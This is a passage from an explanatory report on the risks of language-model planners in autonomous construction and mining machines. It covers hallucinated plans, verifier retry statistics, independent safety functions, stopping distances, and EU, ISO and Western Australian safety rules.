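so each extra metre of distance cuts an obstacle's penalty by 63%. The path planner minimises a combination of distance travelled and penalty.

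In a simulated laboratory building, the route planned with the word "busy" stayed at least 0.48 metres from every obstacle. The route planned with "empty" came within 0.14 metres, and the path planner without any danger scores came within 0.10 metres. The "busy" route was about 38% longer than the "empty" one. A message about electrical work in progress had the same effect on clearance as "busy".

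In this design, the language model produces only scores, so it can't invent a command or put steps in the wrong order. Its scores can still be odd. When the message mentioned freshly poured cement, the danger estimate for the cement rose from 0.21 to 0.71, as it should, but the estimate for a nearby welding station fell from 0.71 to 0.29. Scores also varied between runs. Over 100 runs with only an object's name as input, the estimate for walls averaged 0.41 with a standard deviation of 0.12.

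Amani and Akhavian write that even the worst hallucination leaves the robot performing as well as the standard path planner. But that planner passed within 10 centimetres of an obstacle, which is too close to reassure anyone working nearby. They also cite an error of 20 centimetres in locating a robot from a BIM, which is more than the clearance on the "empty" route. Because the danger score only penalises a route, the robot will still take a corridor with a high score if no other leads to the destination. The site would need a separate rule to close that corridor.

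### Rejecting impossible scoops

A wheel loader needs checks on geometry more than on the order of tasks. *From Prediction to Decision* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a loader whose diffusion model proposes scoops from a pile. Seven numbers define each scoop, including the machine's heading, the length and depth of the cut, and the angle of the bucket.

Conventional software then applies fixed limits. The bucket's path must start and end inside the work area. The ground along the approach must be no more than 0.25 metres high, so that the loader doesn't drive into the pile. The bucket must sweep through at least 0.05 cubic metres of material, and the entry point must usually be within 9 metres of the previous one. The software checks up to 128 proposals and stops when five distinct ones have passed. If fewer than five pass, it replaces them with a set built by fixed geometric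 rules.

A second model predicts how each of the five scoops would change the pile and how much material the bucket would hold. The loader performs the scoop with the largest predicted load, scans the pile again and repeats the process.

On 32 simulated piles, this ranking cut the average number of scoops needed to remove 90% of the material by 17%, from 651.8 to 540.6. The version without ranking used the same geometric filter and also finished all 32 piles, so the reduction comes from choosing among permitted scoops. The experiment doesn't show how many collisions the filter prevented.

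The system also ran on a full-size electric loader with a rated load of 5.5 tonnes. Its onboard computer took 72.4 milliseconds to evaluate five candidates, mostly to prepare the data. Zhang and colleagues say these trials were too limited to show a gain in efficiency. On data recorded from the real loader, the predicted height of the pile was off by an average of 7 centimetres in the areas that changed, compared with about 2 centimetres in the main simulation.

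None of the published limits applies specifically to people. Somebody standing in the approach lane might count as ground higher than 0.25 metres, but only if the latest scan included them. The ranking would also need a different criterion to protect anyone, because the scoop with the largest load may be the most likely to bring down the face of the pile.

### Why more attempts can add risk

After rejecting a plan, software can ask the planner for another. Soh and Lim analyse a system that repeats this until its verifier accepts a plan, and abstains if $q$ attempts fail. The result depends on the share of proposals that are valid ($\rho$), the share of valid proposals that the verifier accepts ($c$) and the share of invalid proposals that it accepts ($\varepsilon$).

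Suppose 5% of independent proposals are valid, and the verifier accepts 90% of valid and 1% of invalid ones. Each attempt then has a $0.05\times0.9=4.5\%$ chance of producing an accepted valid plan and a $0.95\times0.01=0.95\%$ chance of producing an accepted invalid one. The chance that the verifier accepts something is $s=5.45\%$, so over $q$ attempts

$$P_{\text{valid}}=\frac{c\rho}{s}\left[1-(1-s)^q\right],\qquad P_{\text{invalid}}=\frac{\varepsilon(1-\rho)}{s}\left[1-(1-s)^q\right]$$

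and the system abstains with probability $(1-s)^q$.

| Maximum attempts | Valid plan | Invalid plan | No plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 4% | 76% |
| 20 | 56% | 12% | 33% |
| 100 | 82% | 17% | Under 1% |

Invalid proposals outnumber valid ones by 19 to 1, so even if a verifier wrongly accepts only one invalid plan in a hundred, about 17% of accepted plans are invalid, whatever the limit on attempts. Raising the limit from 20 to 100 nearly eliminates runs with no plan, but about one in six of the runs that gain a plan this way ends with an invalid one. If the robot would otherwise have waited safely at the gate, the extra attempts avoid a delay but may lead to an accident.

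Soh and Lim also derive a range of attempts that guarantees a chosen level of reliability. To keep invalid plans below a share $\alpha$ and abstentions below a share $\beta$, it is enough that

$$\frac{\log\beta}{\log(1-c\rho)}\le q\le\frac{\alpha}{\varepsilon(1-\rho)}$$

Keeping abstentions to at most 10% requires allowing at least 51 attempts, but keeping invalid plans to at most 5% allows no more than 5, so no limit on attempts meets both targets. To meet both, the verifier would have to wrongly accept no more than about one in 1,000 invalid plans.

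Improving the planner can help more. If half its proposals were valid and the verifier stayed the same, five attempts would give a valid plan in 94% of runs, an invalid plan in 1% and no plan in 5%.

Valid plans are rarer for long tasks, however, because one bad step spoils a plan. If each step has an independent 95% chance of being right, only 0.6% of 100-step plans are valid, and the system needs about 430 attempts to guarantee an abstention rate of 10% or less. For 200-step plans, it needs about 73,000. Soh and Lim therefore advise checking at intermediate points, such as after loading at the gate, instead of accepting or rejecting only complete plans.

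They also recommend using the reasons for each rejection to improve the next proposal. Each round of feedback has to multiply the share of proposals that are valid. If 0.1% of first proposals are valid, doubling that share each round brings it to 51% by the tenth proposal, while adding 0.1 percentage points each round brings it to only 1%.

### Language and vision models as verifiers

Written rules can't cover everything on a site, so some researchers use a second model as the verifier. *Large Language Models in Human-Robot Collaboration With Cognitive Validation Against Context-Induced Hallucinations* (2025) describes CogniVera, in which one language-model agent validates another's answers while a person and a robot arm assemble a box and communicate by voice. A second model can detect a contradiction that the first one missed, but it is less likely to detect a false assumption that both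 learned from similar training data, such as that a half-finished building has a hoist.

A vision-language model could also watch the robot's surroundings and warn of danger while a plan runs. Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 34,912 frames recorded from robots moving through indoor spaces and pedestrian crowds. The models received 2 to 32 recent images, with or without data on the robot's motion and its distance from obstacles, and labelled the situation safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe.

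A version of Qwen had the best accuracy, 73.4%. That is barely better than labelling every frame safe, which would have been right 71.6% of the time. No version correctly identified more than 1.06% of the unsafe frames, about 15 of 1,419.

The models were better at detecting danger before it arrived. The researchers counted a "potentially unsafe" label as a warning and calculated whether it left the robot time to react and brake. The recordings contained 86 unsafe events, and two versions of InternVL gave a warning before 84 of them. But many of those warnings came too early to be much use. The version with the best timing gave usable warnings for only 19 events, even when the researchers accepted warnings up to five seconds earlier than necessary. It warned too early for 49 events and too late for 11, and missed 7.

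An early warning can still be useful, since a robot can slow down and look again. But a model can score well on coverage by warning most of the time, because the counts include only the 86 unsafe events and not the warnings that no unsafe event followed. One of the two versions that warned before 84 of the events labelled only 54% of all frames correctly.

The models' confidence was also an unreliable sign of whether they were right. With 26 or more images and no other sensor data, InternVL tended to be more confident when it was wrong. Qwen was more confident when it was right. In the version with 32 images, adding motion and distance data raised the share of potentially unsafe frames Qwen identified from 31% to 50%.

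Farooq and colleagues ran the models on recordings, so no warning changed what a robot did. Larger models might do much better, and a construction site might be harder than an office corridor. Even so, these results don't support relying on a small general-purpose model to decide when a machine near people must stop.

A planner that passes tests with harmful instructions may still produce infeasible plans. For example, it may refuse an order to block a fire exit but, given a harmless order, plan to use a hoist that doesn't exist. Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026) studied harmful instructions in *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, using a simulator that checked physical feasibility separately from safety. They found that language models can also write incorrect safety rules.

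### When the planner and verifier share an error

Two verifiers that each wrongly accept 1% of invalid plans would together accept only one invalid plan in 10,000 if their mistakes were independent. But if both use a building information model (BIM) that still shows a dismantled hoist, their mistakes are not independent, and both will accept a plan that relies on the hoist.

Soh and Lim's guarantees assume that the verifier's error rates are the same for every proposal, regardless of earlier ones. An outdated site model breaks that assumption because the verifier accepts the bad hoist plan every time. Feedback can make this worse, since a planner that learns from rejections may stop proposing overloaded trips and blocked ramps and settle on the hoist plan.

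The plan and the check can also share a mistaken goal. In Byrd and colleagues' system, a language model writes the goal that the symbolic planner tries to reach. If the model replaced a washing machine with a shower in the goal, as one did in HEAL, the planner could produce a correct series of actions for turning on the shower. A supervisor who checked a plain-language statement of the goal before planning began would have a good chance of catching the mistake.

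In standard PDDL, a fact that is absent from the description of the scene counts as false. If the camera software doesn't detect a plasterer kneeling in a doorway, "doorway occupied" counts as false and the robot may drive through. Engineers can instead require a recent measurement showing that the doorway is clear before the robot drives through. The robot will then stop more often, including when the camera lens is dirty.

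Even correct data can go out of date during a delivery. The verifier may confirm at 10:00 that the lift is working, but an electrician may switch it off before the robot arrives at 10:06. The software should check each condition again just before the step that depends on it and keep checking while the step runs, as the behaviour trees for the excavator and its trucks do. If it rejects the rest of the plan after the robot has picked up the blocks, the robot will still be holding them.

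## What protects people when the model is still wrong?

Suppose the delivery robot is driving towards a doorway where a plasterer is kneeling. Its site record is out of date, but its planner's confidence is high and its verifier has accepted the plan. A laser scanner on the front of the robot detects a solid object 2 metres ahead. A safety unit, separate from the computer that runs the planner, cuts power to the wheels and applies the brakes. The unit doesn't need to identify the object as a plasterer, and the planner can't override it.

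A verifier judges a plan, often using the same map or camera as the planner. A safety function measures a few physical quantities and acts directly on the brakes or hydraulics. Machines near people usually need several, because each one misses something:

| Safety function | What it does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion zone | A gate or light beam stops the machine when someone enters | A person already inside when the machine starts |
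| Person detection | A scanner, radar or worn tag triggers a slowdown or stop | A person behind an object, or one without a tag |
| Speed and area limits | The machine can't exceed a set speed or leave a set area | A slow, crushing movement inside the area |
| Force limit | A light arm stops when it meets resistance | Heavy machines, whose normal working forces can kill |
| Emergency stop | A person presses a button | A danger that nobody notices in time |
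| Lost-signal response | The machine goes into a safe condition when its connection drops | An unexpected restart when the signal returns |

Limiting contact force is a suitable safeguard only for small robot arms. Stopping a one-tonne delivery robot moving at 1.5 metres per second within 5 centimetres takes an average force of 22,500 newtons. Robot standards limit the force of contact with a person's body to a few hundred newtons at most.

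An emergency stop button works only if someone sees the danger and reaches the button, which a pipelayer in a trench can't do. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), therefore treats emergency stops only as a backup to other protection.

### Why a remote model cannot be the emergency brake

A machine moving at 5 metres per second travels 5 metres during a one-second delay, before braking even begins. A person may also be walking towards it. The distance between them when the danger arises therefore has to be at least

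$$S = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} + v_h\left(t+\frac{v}{a}\right)$$

where $v$ is the machine's speed, $t$ the delay, $a$ the deceleration and $v_h$ the person's walking speed. The last term is the distance the person covers before the machine has stopped. With a deceleration of 2.5 metres per second squared and a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, the results are:

| Delay before braking | Machine's travel before braking | Total stopping distance | Separation needed |
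|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 0.5 m | 5.5 m | 8.9 m |
| 1 second | 5 m | 10 m | 14.8 m |
| 5 seconds | 25 m | 30 m | 41.2 m |

A scanner wired to the brakes might respond in roughly the time shown in the first row. The time in the last row is close to what ChatGPT-4 usually needed to change a plan in Kim and colleagues' painting simulation. The system that checked surveillance video from a mine took about 18 seconds per sample, and the machine would travel 90 metres in that time.

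Newer models respond faster, but the distance a machine needs depends on the longest delay, not the average. If a model in a data centre usually replies in 0.3 seconds and occasionally takes 3, the machine needs enough room for a 3-second delay, and no distance is enough if the connection drops. The European Union's regulation requires the control system of an autonomous mobile machine to perform its safety functions by itself, even when a remote supervisor is giving it orders. A remote model can still help by signalling the machine to slow down early, as long as the machine remains safe if the signal never arrives.

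Slowing the robot helps more than using a faster model. A robot moving at 1 metre per second needs a separation of only 3.4 metres, even with a one-second delay. Many safety scanners therefore use two zones, so that the robot slows when someone enters the outer zone and stops when someone enters the inner one.

### Dust, corners and hidden workers

A scanner can't measure what is behind a stack of plasterboard. The machine should treat the space it can't see as possibly occupied and drive slowly enough to stop within the space it can see. For a visible distance $d$, the highest speed that allows this is

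$$v_{\max}=\sqrt{a^2t^2+2ad}-at$$

With the same brakes and a half-second delay, a machine that can see 20 metres ahead can travel at up to 32 km/h. If dust cuts the view to 5 metres, the limit falls to 14 km/h. If the ground is also wet enough to halve the deceleration, it falls to about 11 km/h. These limits assume that the person stands still. Protecting someone who steps out from behind a pallet 1 metre ahead requires a much lower limit, or a barrier that keeps people from stepping out there.

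Radio tags can reveal a worker behind a wall, and dust affects them much less than it affects cameras. But they protect only people wearing a working tag, and a visitor or delivery driver may not have one. The Wilpinjong bulldozer hit an excavator whose tracking equipment was partly missing and partly broken.

Dust can also make two layers of protection fail at once. Suppose a planner orders a dangerous movement once every 1,000 hours and the person detector misses one person in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, they coincide once in a million hours. Now suppose the air is dusty 2% of the time, and in dust the planner errs once every 50 hours and the detector misses one person in five. Both then fail together about once every 12,000 hours, nearly always in dust. Using a different kind of sensor for the safety function, such as radar when the planner uses cameras, makes simultaneous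 failures less likely.

Engineers rate safety functions by how often their parts fail dangerously. A common target for robots, performance level d in ISO 13849, allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Because that figure covers only faults such as a stuck relay, a buyer needs separate tests of whether a working scanner detects people, including someone lying on the floor below its beam.

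Few public test results of that kind exist, and neither Bedrock nor FieldAI has published any with its safety claims. A convincing test would record how far away the machine detects people who are standing, kneeling and half hidden, in clean air and in dust. It would also record the machine's stopping distance when loaded, on a slope and on wet ground. The crew could repeat a short version with a dummy before each shift. The European Union's regulation supports such checks by requiring that users be able to test the safety functions, where applicable, and that machines come with any special equipment needed for the tests.

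### When stopping is not safe

An excavator holding a pipe over a trench can't safely freeze, and a haul truck that brakes hard on a wet ramp may slide. In the collision at BHP's Jimblebar mine, an unloaded autonomous truck lost traction and slid into the path of a loaded one, according to Fully Loaded's *WA examining autonomous truck collisions*. A safety function can therefore command an infeasible action, just as a planner can. The truck's speed limit has to drop as soon as it rains, before the truck needs to brake.

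*Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (Department of Mines and Petroleum, 2015), a code of practice, defines a safe state as one in which a hazardous event is unlikely if autonomous activity continues, whether the equipment is running or shut down. An excavator with a suspended pipe would have to keep its hydraulics powered to hold the load and then lower it.

The European Union's regulation contains similar conditions. An emergency stop must not create additional risks, and it may have to trigger protective movements. If power or communication fails, the machine must not drop anything it is holding, and nothing may prevent it from stopping.

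Restarting a machine when its signal returns needs as much care as stopping it when the signal is lost. The two Western Australian haul trucks stopped as designed, but then restarted and drove forward just as operators were about to board. The European rules allow a machine in automatic mode to restart without human intervention only if this creates no hazard. On a busy site, that probably means waiting for someone to confirm that the area is clear, and discarding the old command so that the planner has to make a new plan from current data.

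### A closed pit and a shared building site

In an open-pit mine, the strongest protection is to keep people away from autonomous machines. The Department of Mines and Petroleum's code recommends separating autonomous machines from staffed ones where possible, controlling entry points, protecting the perimeter and considering separate roads for light vehicles. If a truck's planner then hallucinates a clear road, the error mostly endangers other machines.

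People still have to enter the area sometimes. Under the code, mine planners should consider where they put fuel stations, workshops and crib rooms (places where miners eat), because each one inside the area gives someone a reason to go in. Before a mechanic approaches a truck, control room staff have to know the mechanic is there, the truck has to be out of autonomous mode, and somebody has to isolate its power and block its wheels. The mechanic should keep the key or lock until the work is finished, so that nobody in a distant control room can restart the truck. The code also recommends that a member of the autonomous mining team brief emergency crews before they enter and, if necessary, escort them.

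The code calls for calibration and testing after repairs, upgrades or other system changes. A technician who replaces a bumper could leave the scanner tilted by 2 degrees, which shifts its beam by about 35 centimetres at 10 metres. The beam might then pass over a kneeling worker, or hit the ground and cause constant false stops.

A building site has far fewer natural boundaries. Electricians, plasterers and delivery drivers work for different firms, and a route that was empty in the morning may be somebody's workplace by noon. Some jobs also require people to work near the machine, such as laying pipe in a trench the excavator has just dug.

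The site can separate people and the robot in time instead of space. The excavator digs 10 metres of trench, moves back and rests its bucket on the ground, and somebody isolates the hydraulics before the pipelayers climb in. If each handover takes six minutes and the crew makes ten a day, the handovers take an hour, so people will be tempted to skip them. A lock that makes the handover quicker may improve safety more than another warning sign.

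### What the rules require

The European Union's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to Northern Ireland Assembly documents. Until then, the 2006 Machinery Directive remains in force. An EU document on the Austrian Parliament's website notes that the directive assumes that a machine has a driver or operator and sets no requirements for autonomous machines.

The new regulation allows two ways of protecting people from an autonomous mobile machine. The machine can work in an enclosed zone surrounded by guards or protective devices, or it can carry devices that detect people, animals and other obstacles. The manufacturer determines through a risk assessment whether the machine needs both. A person must also be able to supervise the machine remotely, and the machine must not run when this supervisory function is off.

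The supervisor may only start the machine, stop it or move it to a safe position, and only when they can see its movements and working area, directly or through a camera. Read literally, this condition applies even to a remote stop, which is another reason not to rely on the supervisor to stop the machine.

Some European Union requirements directly address learned behaviour. A machine with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" must not act beyond its defined task and movement space. It must also record data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems, and a year of those records must be available to the owner or authorities if a regulator asks for proof of compliance. A limit on movement space would stop a delivery robot that tried to fetch blocks from a hallucinated hoist outside the fence, but it would not help if the robot hallucinated a clear doorway inside the fence.

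It is unclear whether the term "self-evolving" covers the many person detectors that learn from images in the factory and never change on site. The European Union's explanatory recitals limit outside certification to safety software that uses machine learning and whose behaviour evolves, and they exclude software that cannot learn or evolve. A manufacturer could argue that a factory-trained detector no longer evolves, while a regulator could point out that nobody programmed its behaviour by hand.

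A planner that has no safety function seems to fall outside this certification rule. It is still subject to the general duty that errors in a control system's logic must not lead to hazardous situations, whether or not the system learns. Where current technology can't meet the regulation's objectives, designers must come as close as possible.

In July 2026, the European Union exempted machinery from most of the direct requirements of the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, to avoid overlap. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these should apply by 2 August 2028. They are to reflect the act's rules on matters such as risk management, accuracy, human oversight and the reporting of serious incidents.

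An AI component counts as high-risk here only if it is a safety component and the product needs an outside conformity assessment. A learned person detector could well qualify, but a learned planner on an excavator with a conventional scanner might not, even though the planner is the part that hallucinates. Excluding the planner is defensible if the scanner protects everyone, but a scanner that covers the ground ahead won't stop the excavator from swinging a load over someone's head.

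Outside the European Union, the main rules deal mostly with the machine and the workplace:

| Rule or standard | What it covers | Treatment of learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 17757:2019 | Autonomous earth-moving and mining machines, with their software and infrastructure | No separate category for it in the published scope |
| ISO 10218:2025 | Industrial robots and the workplaces built around them | Mainly the robot's hazards, however its software was made |
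| Western Australia's 2015 code | Autonomous equipment in mines, except underground coal mines | Changes and system failures, but not learning as such |
| US workplace and mining rules | Employers' duties, equipment, maintenance and training | Mostly the hazard, whatever controls the machine |

ISO's *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2019) was reviewed in 2024 and is still current. It suits an autonomous excavator on a building site as well as a haul truck. BSI's *Earth moving machinery and mining autonomous and semi autonomous machine system safety* adds that many of its provisions can apply to other autonomous worksite machines, which could include a delivery robot, but that it doesn't cover remote control. ISO 10218 suits a fixed drilling or bricklaying arm better than a vehicle. These standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

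The Work Health and Safety Act 2020 and the Government of Western Australia's *Work Health and Safety (Mines) Regulations 2022* (2022) have replaced the 1994 act behind the state's code for autonomous mining. The state's regulator still publishes the code, and ABLIS's *Safe Mobile Autonomous Mining in Western Australia Code of Practice*, a government listing for businesses, presents it as a way to meet the current duties. The code isn't itself binding, but courts may use it as evidence of what a mine operator should have known. Under the code, an autonomous operation should be at least as safe as a staffed one even when communications fail, which is a useful benchmark.

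Its list of reportable incidents is less useful for studying hallucinations. A machine that fails to stop on command or starts without an all-clear is reportable, but one that fails to start is not. If a planner hallucinates a clear route and the scanner stops the truck in time, the event may fit none of the categories, and the regulator would then not learn how often the scanner had to correct the model.

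In the United States, the workplace regulator OSHA has traditionally overseen robots without a robot-specific standard, relying on the employer's general duty to remove recognised serious hazards and on equipment rules. For example, an earthmover with a blocked rear view needs a reversing alarm or a person giving signals. MSHA, the mine regulator, requires workers to switch off machinery and block it against hazardous motion before repairs. A rule it adopted in December 2023 also requires written safety programmes for mobile equipment at surface mines. These duties apply to a machine run by a foundation model, but they do little to help an inspector judge whether the model is fit for the job.

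### Who must assess a new model or a changed site?

Under the European regulation, responsibility for a change depends on who makes it and whether the manufacturer planned for it. The European Union expects the original risk assessment to cover software updates that the manufacturer foresees when it sells the machine. For example, a manufacturer that plans to replace the planner every six months should assess the risks of doing so before the first sale.

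A contractor who installs a different planner may take on the manufacturer's duties, including a new conformity assessment. This happens if the change is a "substantial modification". The manufacturer must not have planned the change, it must create a hazard or increase a risk, and the machine must then need either new protective devices that alter its safety control system or new measures to keep it stable and strong. Converting an ordinary excavator to run without an operator would probably meet all three conditions, since the machine would need a way to detect people.

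A smaller change can fall below this threshold and still be dangerous. Suppose a new planner drives the delivery robot past open doorways at 2 metres per second, where the old one drove at 1. The braking distance quadruples, but if the existing scanner is still adequate, the robot needs no new device and the change may not count as substantial. The employer would still need to check the routes. A hard speed limit in the safety unit would avoid the problem, because no planner could exceed it.

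The European Union requires machines to identify the installed software they need to operate safely, and to record changes to installed software. A planning model that runs in a data centre isn't installed on the machine, so its supplier might replace it without the change appearing in the machine's log. A contractor can use the purchase agreement to require a fixed version and notice before any change.

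Taking down a hoist or opening a new corridor changes the site without modifying the robot, so whoever runs the site is responsible for managing the change. Under the Department of Mines and Petroleum's code, system builders supply information about the remaining risks, and mine operators include it in their safety plans, control changes, retrain people and seek the builder's advice if they alter the system. The code also calls for approval before a change to the system's design or settings and for acceptance tests afterwards. On a building site with a dozen subcontractors, the main contractor would have to name one person with the authority to keep the robot parked until somebody has checked the new layout.

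### Strict separation or supervised sharing

Strict separation protects people even from unanticipated errors. A fence works equally well against a hallucinated hoist, a physically impossible swing and an untested planner update. Engineers also don't have to prove that a detector will recognise people in every posture, in any clothing and through dust. The fence is weakest at the gate and when repair crews work inside it, but mines have long experience of controlling both risks.

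Supporters of shared work can answer that a fence often just moves the danger. If the robot has to leave its blocks at a barrier, people carry them the rest of the way up the stairs, and if handovers take too long, crews climb over the fence. A small robot that moves at walking pace, stops within half a metre and carries an independently tested scanner may be safer than the manual work it replaces. A supervisor can also notice that a ramp is getting muddy before any sensor reports a fault, but will notice much less when watching ten machines.

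Whether a robot and people should share a space under supervision or take turns in it should depend mainly on what happens if the robot fails once to detect someone. A slow inspection robot might bruise a shin, so supervised sharing is reasonable. An excavator could kill a pipelayer, and its maker can't show that detection failures are rare enough without published results for people who are kneeling or half hidden in a trench. The excavator and the crew should therefore take turns.
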